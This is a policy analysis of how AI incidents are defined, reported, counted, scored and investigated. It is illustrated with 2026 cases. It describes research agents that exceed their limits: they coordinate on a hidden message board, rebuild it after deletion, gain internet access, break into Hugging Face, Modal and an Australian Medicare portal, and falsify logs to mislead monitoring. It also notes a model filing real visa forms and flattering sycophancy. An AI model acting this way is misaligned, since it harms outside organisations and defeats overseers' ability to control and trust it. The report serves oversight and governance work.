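AI systems have no equivalent of a car's crash sensor to detect an incident, so companies and regulators rely on written definitions to decide which events to report and count, and which records to preserve. In 2025 there was no consensus on what counted as an AI "incident", and laws and guidance since then have added more definitions.

### From hazard to harm

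Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the path to harm into four stages. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. It becomes a situation when the system comes into contact with the outside world. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is an event that caused harm. They call hazards and situations "issues" or "flaws", and near misses and harm events "incidents".

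In the invented late-payment example, the agent's unnecessary permission to send email was a hazard, which became a situation when the company connected the agent to real customers. Sending three accurate reminders without approval was a near miss. If the agent had sent a reminder to a customer who had already paid, and the customer had paid again, that would have been a harm event.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, counts events that could plausibly have led to an incident as AI hazards. It would therefore call a near miss a hazard, while Wei and Heim would call it an incident. Statistics that use the two sets of definitions can't simply be added together.

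People also confuse incidents with three related things. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, and it may exist for years without causing any event. In a security breach, a person or program gets into a system without permission. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that a cybersecurity incident targets information or a computer system, whereas a control incident originates from an AI system. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both, but one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

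A policy violation breaks a rule, whether or not it has consequences. A user who asks a chatbot for malware and gets a refusal has probably violated the provider's policy, but nothing has gone wrong. Things can also go wrong without a violation, as when Claude sent the false murder tip without breaking any written instruction against submitting forms.

### Five definitions compared

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts reports from anyone, covers "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves AI. Because the harm need only be alleged, its editors can list an event before anyone has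 proved what happened.

The EU AI Act uses the narrower term "serious incident". The term covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" by four branches:

1. Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
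2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test meant to provoke it.

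According to Sidhu and colleagues, New York's amended RAISE Act adopts the same definition. An earlier version tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The US agencies' term "control incident" covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's "explicit or implicit" policies, controls or security measures. The word "implicit" matters because nobody can list every forbidden action in advance. A control near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of one.

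| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Does it matter who or what caused the event? | Does testing count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | No, if AI led to the harm directly or indirectly | Yes, as part of development |
| AI Incident Database | No, near harm is enough | No, if AI was involved | Yes |
| EU serious incident | Yes | No, if AI led to the harm directly or indirectly | Mostly not before a system reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions |
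| SB 53 and RAISE | Yes for the first three branches, no for the fourth | Yes, most branches name a particular cause | Yes, except deception in a test meant to provoke it |
| Control incident or near-miss | No | Yes, actions that the operator or an attacker directed don't count | Yes |

None of these definitions requires proof that anyone was careless. That makes early reporting easier, since it can take months to work out who was at fault.

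### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that it had contained an attack on its systems by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the breach.

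OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May, when the company was training research models it didn't plan to release. In many training tasks, the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. On May 12 one of them left a note for the others in an internal software service, which gradually became a message board. On May 26 an agent reached the internet.

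An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the next problem did not know how significant that activity was. On July 4 the agents' heavy use of the software service caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

By July 8 the agents had restored the message board and their internet access. Many were stuck on a hacking test and began looking for the answers on other companies' systems. They took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test data to a public page. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

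From July 13 the agents turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on July 19 led to an investigation, which linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

In Wei and Heim's terms, the internet connection on May 26 was a near miss and the break-in at Hugging Face was a harm event. Under the agencies' definition, the May connection was arguably a control incident, because an agent had got around a limit on its access. A company using this definition would have had a reason to investigate six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such warning signs.

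On August 10 an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody died or was hurt, which rules out the first and third parts of the law's definition of an incident, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

It is less clear whether the fourth branch applies. The law excludes only evaluations meant to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking skill, though KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. METR also found that the agents had falsified small parts of their logs, which looks like an attempt to mislead OpenAI's monitoring. It is harder to determine whether that deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI called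 the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

### The visa applications

A much less serious case involved an Anthropic model that submitted real visa forms after its practice copy failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application for a nonimmigrant visa in May and 19 more in August. According to Hoefer, the State Department said its systems were never compromised.

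Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists "submitting a sensitive form on a real website" as one of four categories of behaviour the company disclosed on October 9. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than its models' earlier break-ins. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, attributes the account of the visa applications to a State Department spokesman.

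The political response was larger than the harm. On the day Anthropic disclosed the incidents, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the incidents had led the White House to require reports from AI developers.

Hoefer thinks the case looks much like a control incident, since nobody told the model to leave its practice task. The doubt is over the word "significant" in the definition. One incomplete form that nobody processed might not qualify, but the same failure 19 times in a month is more likely to.

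### Testing the definitions

Two more cases help show how the definitions differ. In the first, a user jailbreaks a model, getting past its safeguards with a specially written prompt, and obtains dangerous instructions that nobody uses. In the second, a shopping assistant misreads a returns policy in a million conversations and costs each user $3. These verdicts are based on the wording of each definition, and only the Hugging Face verdict under SB 53 comes from officials.

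| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Jailbreak by a user | $3 lost in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Probably: agents intruded on another company's property and took private data | No: no listed harm, so at most a hazard | No: a hazard | Probably: a series of events harmed people's property |
| AI Incident Database | Yes: harm to another company | Doubtful: it's hard to say who was nearly harmed | Only if harm came close | Yes, if somebody notices and submits it |
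| EU serious incident | Unclear: the harm may not be "serious", and the Act exempts much testing | No: no listed harm | No: no harm occurred | Unclear: each loss is trivial, but the total is $3 million |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No, according to California officials | No: no injury, catastrophe or known deception | No: no injury or catastrophe | No: far below $1 billion |
| Control incident | Yes: agents broke limits without instruction | Probably, if 20 submissions are "significant" | No: the user directed the model | No: the assistant was wrong but stayed within its task |

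Under the control definition, the agencies would learn about an agent that escapes its limits and hurts nobody, but not about a chatbot that stays within its limits and gives a million people bad advice. Harm-based definitions such as the OECD's would cover the chatbot but not the agent. A government that wants to know about both needs two categories, because stretching "control" to cover every wrong answer would make the term too broad to be useful.

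The jailbreak falls outside nearly all of these definitions, yet in June a claimed jailbreak led to one of the US government's strongest responses. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. Such a discovery is best treated as a vulnerability report, because it can be urgent even though no incident has happened, and developers need time to fix the weakness before the details spread.

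### Where to set the threshold

The Hugging Face incident is the best argument against a narrow reporting threshold. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, yet California, where OpenAI is based, had no right to a report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities, but that the public learned of recent cases through voluntary disclosures, independent research, hacked companies and government evaluators. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Without such a rule, outsiders can't tell whether other developers that report nothing have had no incidents or near misses.

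The emergency office defended SB 53 by saying it was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A narrow definition helps companies tell what they must report and lets officials read every report carefully. However, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed. An absence of reports might therefore mean that the threshold is too high, that companies are ignoring it or that nothing serious has happened.

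A broad threshold could overwhelm the people who read the reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that high alert volumes already burden companies' own monitoring staff. Anthropic's wide search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second look and confirmed four incidents. If every flag had required a report, the government would have received 2.3 million reports for each confirmed incident.

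Companies that fear punishment might report trivial events to protect themselves, or describe serious ones so cautiously that nobody learns from them. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, partly because the prospect of fines discourages candid reports. A broader definition extends this conflict to more events, so penalties for failing to report should be separate from penalties for the event itself.

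The volume problem is a much stronger argument against reporting every alert than against reporting confirmed control failures. OpenAI's breach would have added one report, or perhaps a few. A sensible rule would require prompt individual reports when an agent gains unauthorised access to an outside system or defeats its developer's monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Minor cases, such as a single stray form, could go into a periodic summary. California could collect these through an existing requirement. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries don't have to list events, but the state could add a section for them.

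### One failure or many?

The number of incidents depends on what counts as one incident. The visa case could be 20 incidents (one per form), two (the May and August filings) or one (the model's tendency to work around a broken page). The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents and, by Hugging Face's count, more than 17,000 automated actions, but most accounts describe it as one incident.

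All four break-ins that Anthropic reported came from misconfigured tests built by the same partner. Someone studying the damage would count four incidents, while an engineer looking for what to fix might count one, the mistake in the test setup.

It can also be hard to say when an incident ends. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were back online. If the rebuild ended the first incident, OpenAI had two incidents and apparently dealt with the first quickly. But there was only one, running from May to July, if an incident lasts until somebody removes its cause. Counting it as one is more useful for learning because it shows that the repair failed.

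Incident rates are also hard to compare because they depend on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's first search found about one break-in per 47,000 transcripts, and its wider search found one per 120 million. The rate fell because the wider search added a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work, most of which gave a model little chance to break into anything, and not because the models had become 2,500 times safer.

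A practical solution is to give each underlying cause one incident number, and count the events, affected organisations, affected people and opportunities for failure separately. The visa case would then be one incident with 20 submissions and one affected agency. The shopping assistant's error would be one incident with a million affected users, so it wouldn't be overlooked just because each loss was small. If investigators later found two causes, they could split the record and keep the original counts.

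### Severity scales

A severity scale would let regulators deal with the worst cases first and compare companies more fairly. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. The agencies suggest considering what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but they leave a common scoring system for future work. Until there is one, companies may rate similar incidents differently.

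The OECD grades harm by named levels, from an ordinary incident to a "serious AI incident" to an "AI disaster". This works for damage that has already occurred, but it would leave the visa applications ungraded and might rank the Hugging Face breach below a routine software fault that cost more money.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which nuclear regulators use, also covers failures that cause no harm. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl was rated 7. An event that releases no radiation can still reach level 3 if it leaves a plant with almost no working safeguards.

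AI companies could adopt the same idea with two scores, one for harm and one for safeguard failure. The Hugging Face case would get a moderate score for harm and a very high one for safeguard failure, since the agents crossed several barriers and reached two companies' internal systems. The visa applications would score near zero for harm and somewhat higher for safeguard failure. The shopping assistant would score zero for safeguard failure but could score higher than the visa applications for harm, because of the $3 million total.

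Nuclear regulators use an event's highest rating as its overall level. For AI it would be better to publish both scores, because a single number could make a costly billing error look the same as an agent that nearly escaped its developer's control. The control score will also be less certain. Engineers know roughly which barriers stand between a reactor and a release of radiation, but nobody has comparable knowledge for an AI agent, and OpenAI learned that some barriers were missing only after the agents had passed the points where they were needed.

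## Duties to report, deadlines and independent investigation

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines an incident report as a formal notification to a designated government body. It treats the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments as separate. Under this definition, a company that describes a failure only on its own blog has not filed an incident report.

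### Four clocks

The same report can look prompt or very late, depending on which date the count starts from. Every reported event has at least four dates: when it happened, when somebody detected it, when the company decided that it should tell others, and when it told them. Hoefer finds at least three separate clocks in the Philadelphia case.

The best public record of these dates comes from Australia, where the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November 2026 about a breach by an OpenAI agent. OpenAI had asked an internal research model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the model first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare,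 Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The dates were as follows:

1. The model broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time.
2. By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of agent runs.
3. At some point after that, OpenAI decided to tell the Australian government. The published timeline gives no date for the decision.
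4. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, 29 days after the documented detection, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

Australian officials were slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message about 35 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, and said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

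The first report may also have been wrong. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the model had obtained credentials and internal files. Early reports often contain mistakes, so a reporting system needs to require corrections as well as a first notice.

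Anthropic's two best-known October disclosures followed a similar pattern. In the visa applications case, Curi and colleagues report that Anthropic contacted the State Department the day before it published its account.

| Event | Happened | Detected | Affected body told | Time undetected | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
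| Philadelphia murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | About four months for the first | Under three weeks |

In all three cases the longest delay came before the company knew that anything had happened.

### Where the law starts counting

Legal reporting deadlines normally start when a company detects an event or reaches some judgment about it. The table lists the main rules as of December 2026.

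| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | When the deadline starts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Provider or deployer becomes aware of the serious incident | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | Voluntary way to meet a duty already in force |
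| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Developer discovers the critical safety incident | In force |
| California, SB 53, imminent danger | Frontier developers to a suitable public safety authority | 24 hours | Developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers to a state office | 72 hours | Developer learns of the incident, or has reason to believe it occurred | Starts 1 January 2027 |
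| China, generative AI measures | Providers to the relevant authorities | No fixed number of days | Provider discovers illegal content | In force |
| US securities rules | Public companies to investors | 4 business days | Company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | In force |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers up to two days to report widespread breaches of EU law and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report deaths and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Within those limits, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and may send an incomplete report first. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its rules for those, so the article applies to almost nothing yet.

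Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has separately required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission has been able to fine those that don't since August 2026. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which is a different document from the code on marking AI content, sets specific deadlines for these reports. They match Article 73's, with an additional five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights.

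Companies that sign the Code also promise to send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Suppose a model helps to shut down a power grid and the company takes 100 days to resolve the problem. If the company files each report as late as allowed, it sends the first on day 2, updates on days 30, 58 and 86, and the final report on day 160. The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action, and the company must keep the records for at least five years.

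California's law lets a developer amend a report when it learns more, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) says the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, and the difference in wording is just as important. A developer with good evidence but no certainty has to report in New York, whereas in California it could argue that it had not yet "discovered" a critical safety incident. Illinois requires an annual audit, which may also uncover events that the developer never reported.

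China's rules started from a concern about content. Article 14 of its 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. An AI failure that was also a cybersecurity incident could fall under broader measures in force since November 2025. These give most network operators four hours to report the more serious incidents, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. The deadlines are far shorter than those in any of the American or European AI rules, but the measures were designed for outages and data leaks, not for agents that exceed their instructions.

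Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that under US securities law, a public company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it determines that the incident is material to investors. Because the company could in theory take months to decide, the rule also requires it to do so "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. Most AI reporting rules lack this protection.

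### Testing the deadlines on the Medicare breach

If each of these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and had started on 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, the Code's five days for cybersecurity breaches on 17 August, and California's 15 days on 27 August. OpenAI's notice on 10 September would have missed all three. But even the strictest deadline would have shortened the 83 days between the breach and the email by only 26, because OpenAI didn't know about the breach for the first 54.

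Most of these rules probably would not have applied even if the portal had been in the right place. Nobody was hurt, so the breach would have fallen below California's threshold. All 50 US states have data breach laws, but these cover particular kinds of personal information, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached any. Merken and Scarcella note that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or rule for its industry.

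A deadline that starts at detection can also discourage companies from looking. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed old runs after the breach of Hugging Face. A company that never searched its records would have had nothing to report, and its deadline would not have started. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring regular searches and limiting how long a company may take to decide whether a finding is reportable. The Code partly addresses the problem by requiring signatories to follow news reports, research and incident databases, and to give users and outsiders a clear way to report problems.

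By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most were from May or June, so the public typically learned of them three and a half to five and a half months after they happened. Publication on this scale is useful, and no US law clearly required it, but OpenAI still chooses which cases to publish, when, and in how much detail. The 19 cases also don't show that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than those of companies that have published fewer, because a company that searches harder will find more.

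### What Washington has asked for

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA imposes no fines or legal duties. Its last three recommended practices for developers are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly, in that order. An NSA (2026) press release gives examples of the events covered, such as an agent moving sensitive data to an unauthorised system or exploiting a vulnerability to get into one.

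The White House used much stronger language. On 9 October its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement didn't explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. It also didn't define "incident" or specify whether "immediately" meant after the event, after detection or after an investigation.

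The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The task force's statement instead referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies. Six of those companies had signed an accord with President Trump in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

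Companies would still be unwise to ignore the demand. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whom the task force put in charge of designing a reporting process, has threatened to use export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The government had already used such controls against Anthropic in June. The threat may get reports in faster than a statute would, but companies can't look up what they must report, and they have no clear way to challenge a decision that they reported too little. They may therefore report whatever they think will please officials, which would make the records hard to compare.

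### What the authorities have received

Very little of what companies have reported is public. GovAI notes that OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but the EU system does not require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must publish an annual summary that combines and anonymises the reports. If only two or three companies have reported incidents, that summary may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

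The broadest comparison of national systems is Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published in November. The comparison used public information up to the end of August to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. Fewer than 30% of the countries (seven at most) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. There were also particularly clear gaps in emergency response, reviews after incidents and information exchange across borders.

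These findings cover only whether systems exist, so a country could score well with a reporting portal that nobody uses. A country with good private channels could also score badly, because the team counted only what was public. The finding about borders fits the Medicare case well. An American company found that its agent had broken into an Australian government system, and the message reached Australia through an inbox meant for the public.

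Companies may be no better prepared than governments. When the Future of Life Institute compared developers in late 2025, it found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. All five may have had unpublished procedures, and the events of 2026 have probably led to new ones.

### After the report

A report is useful only if someone acts on it, and the first step is to preserve the evidence. Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. For software, this usually conflicts little with the need to stop the harm, because a company can switch a system off and save a copy of the model, its instructions, its permissions and its logs before changing anything. The company also has to suspend automatic deletion, or the logs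 may disappear while staff are still deciding whether the event was serious.

In a root cause analysis, investigators ask why each failure was possible until they reach something that the company can change. In the Medicare case, the direct cause was a flaw in the portal that let outsiders run commands without a password. Fixing that flaw would protect only that portal. The research model also lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, had live internet access, and went beyond its task when it could not find the published figures. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI responded by blocking live internet access in the affected research environments and expanding its monitoring. Those measures limit what such a model can reach without changing its tendency to go beyond the task.

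A developer can correct a deployed model in several ways. Changing its instructions takes minutes but may not work reliably. Removing a tool, such as the ability to browse the web, prevents one kind of harm and leaves the rest of the product running. Retraining can address the behaviour itself but takes longer and may cause new problems. A rollback replaces the new version with an older one.

OpenAI used two of these methods in April 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Users complained within days. OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. It traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the formal tests and user trials looked good. None of its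 release tests measured flattery. OpenAI therefore made lasting corrections to its release process as well as the model.

A developer can roll back a model only where it controls the copies. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it could restore an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this. Z.ai also releases open-weight models, and for those it can only publish a warning and a better version.

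The last step is to check the fix before resuming work. NIST, NSA and CISA treat this as a separate practice, and OpenAI's failed repair before the Hugging Face breach shows why it matters. The check is difficult when failures are rare. Anthropic's first search found about one break-in per 47,000 cybersecurity runs. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 141,000 runs without a break-in to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

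Testing a fix is much easier if investigators can recreate the conditions that caused the failure. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, Claude took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If a fix had made no difference under those conditions, the chance of 13 clean runs in a row would be 0.79^13, or a little under 5%. About a dozen well-chosen tests can therefore show an improvement, but it would take many more to show that the failure has become rare. Recreating the conditions requires the exact instructions, tools and web pages, which is another reason to preserve them.

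### Investigators who cannot give orders

In most of the AI incidents of 2026, the company whose model caused the event also led the investigation. In aviation, the investigator is separate from both the company involved and the regulator. The FAA writes the safety rules for US aviation and certifies aircraft, so its own mistakes may contribute to an accident. The NTSB investigates accidents. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, and made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise both.

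The NTSB has only about 400 staff and can't employ an expert on every engine and control system, so it relies on a party system. After an accident, it invites organisations with useful technical knowledge to take part, typically the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. The FAA always takes part in aviation cases. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers. Their specialists help collect and check the facts, and they can propose conclusions. The NTSB's staff do the analysis, and its board members vote on the probable cause.

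The obvious weakness is that the parties may be to blame for the accident. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing, a party to the investigation, could not find the records of its staff removing the panel at the factory, and the security video had been overwritten. That June, after a Boeing executive gave journalists details that the NTSB had not released, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information but let it remain a party. The board could discipline a company it depended on, but doing so could not recover the missing records.

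The NTSB can subpoena evidence, but it can only recommend changes, not order them. The Department of Transportation has to answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. Recipients adopt roughly four in five recommendations, sometimes very slowly. The 25-hour cockpit voice recorder, for example, took about eight years to become a requirement on new aircraft. The NTSB's lack of power has an advantage, since an investigator who doesn't have to write or defend the rules can recommend what the evidence supports, even if it would be expensive or embarrassing for the regulator.

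An AI version could work in much the same way. For the Hugging Face breach, the parties might have been OpenAI, Hugging Face, the cloud platform Modal and an outside evaluator such as METR. Each held part of the record, and an investigator with subpoena power could have combined them without relying on OpenAI to choose what to share. But the investigator would depend on the developer even more than the NTSB depends on Boeing, because examining a model means running it, probably on the developer's own computers, whereas aircraft wreckage can be examined in a hangar.

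NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence has the most relevant expertise of any US government body and helped to write the October guidance. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also imposes export controls. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. An investigator that answers to officials who also threaten companies and promote the industry would lack the separation that makes the NTSB credible.

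### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends changes to the state and EU reporting systems, and covers most of the gaps in the cases above. It asks policymakers to:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
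4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, meaning legal protection for those who report.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have brought the Hugging Face breach, and possibly the Medicare one, under a reporting law. The fourth might have let Hugging Face learn several days sooner whose agents had attacked it. The fifth and seventh would make it possible to find out whether a repair had worked.

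Cost is the most common objection to rules like these. Investigations with their own staff and computing are expensive, and so is storing detailed logs, but the developers concerned are among the richest companies in the world, and the NTSB covers all of US transport on roughly $140 million a year. The objection is stronger for smaller companies, but rules can include a threshold, as in California, which already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Users also lose some privacy when data is preserved, though less if the strictest rules apply only to internal tests and to agents' tool calls.

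Secrecy is harder to deal with. A full report on the Medicare breach would have described a way into a government server before anyone had fixed the flaw. Reports can also reveal training methods to competitors. Staged disclosure helps with security flaws. The developer tells the affected organisation at once, gives the authority a confidential report, and publishes an account after the repair. This helps less with training methods, which may stay valuable for years and may also have caused the failure. Someone other than the developer should decide which details of those methods to withhold.

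The objection about expertise is partly right today. Few people outside the leading companies understand how they train their models, and governments struggle to match the companies' pay. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, also leaves basic questions to future work, including how to collect evidence and how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. A party system would let a small public team use the companies' engineers while drawing the conclusions itself. The team would still need a few people who could tell when those engineers were wrong.

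Governments do not have to adopt all seven at once. They could begin with the rules on preserving data and reporting events from internal testing, which need little new expertise. Without these rules, an independent investigator would often find that the evidence was gone or that nobody had reported the event. A new investigative body could then start with two or three serious cases a year. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, would also accept voluntary reports and reports from the public. These would matter most when agents break into other people's systems, since the victim may notice before the developer does.

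## Near-miss reporting and protection for those who report

Reporting laws mostly concern events that have already done serious harm. A near miss, which could have caused harm but didn't, can reveal the same danger if the right people hear about it. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier, narrowly missed the mountain and landed safely. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

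The argument for near-miss reporting has four premises: near misses share causes with accidents, they are more frequent, people will report them if the law protects those who do, and somebody will act on the reports. The TWA crash is a good example of a shared cause. But people remember it because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often a near miss gives warning of an accident.

### The dispute over Heinrich's triangle

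In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 events that hurt nobody. Safety managers still draw these figures as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many infer that reducing the small events at the bottom will reduce deaths in proportion.

Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, review the objections. Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can check the ratio. The safety writer Fred Manuele argues that fatal accidents often happen without warning from smaller ones. For example, halving the number of sprained ankles at a factory may not reduce the risk of an explosion.

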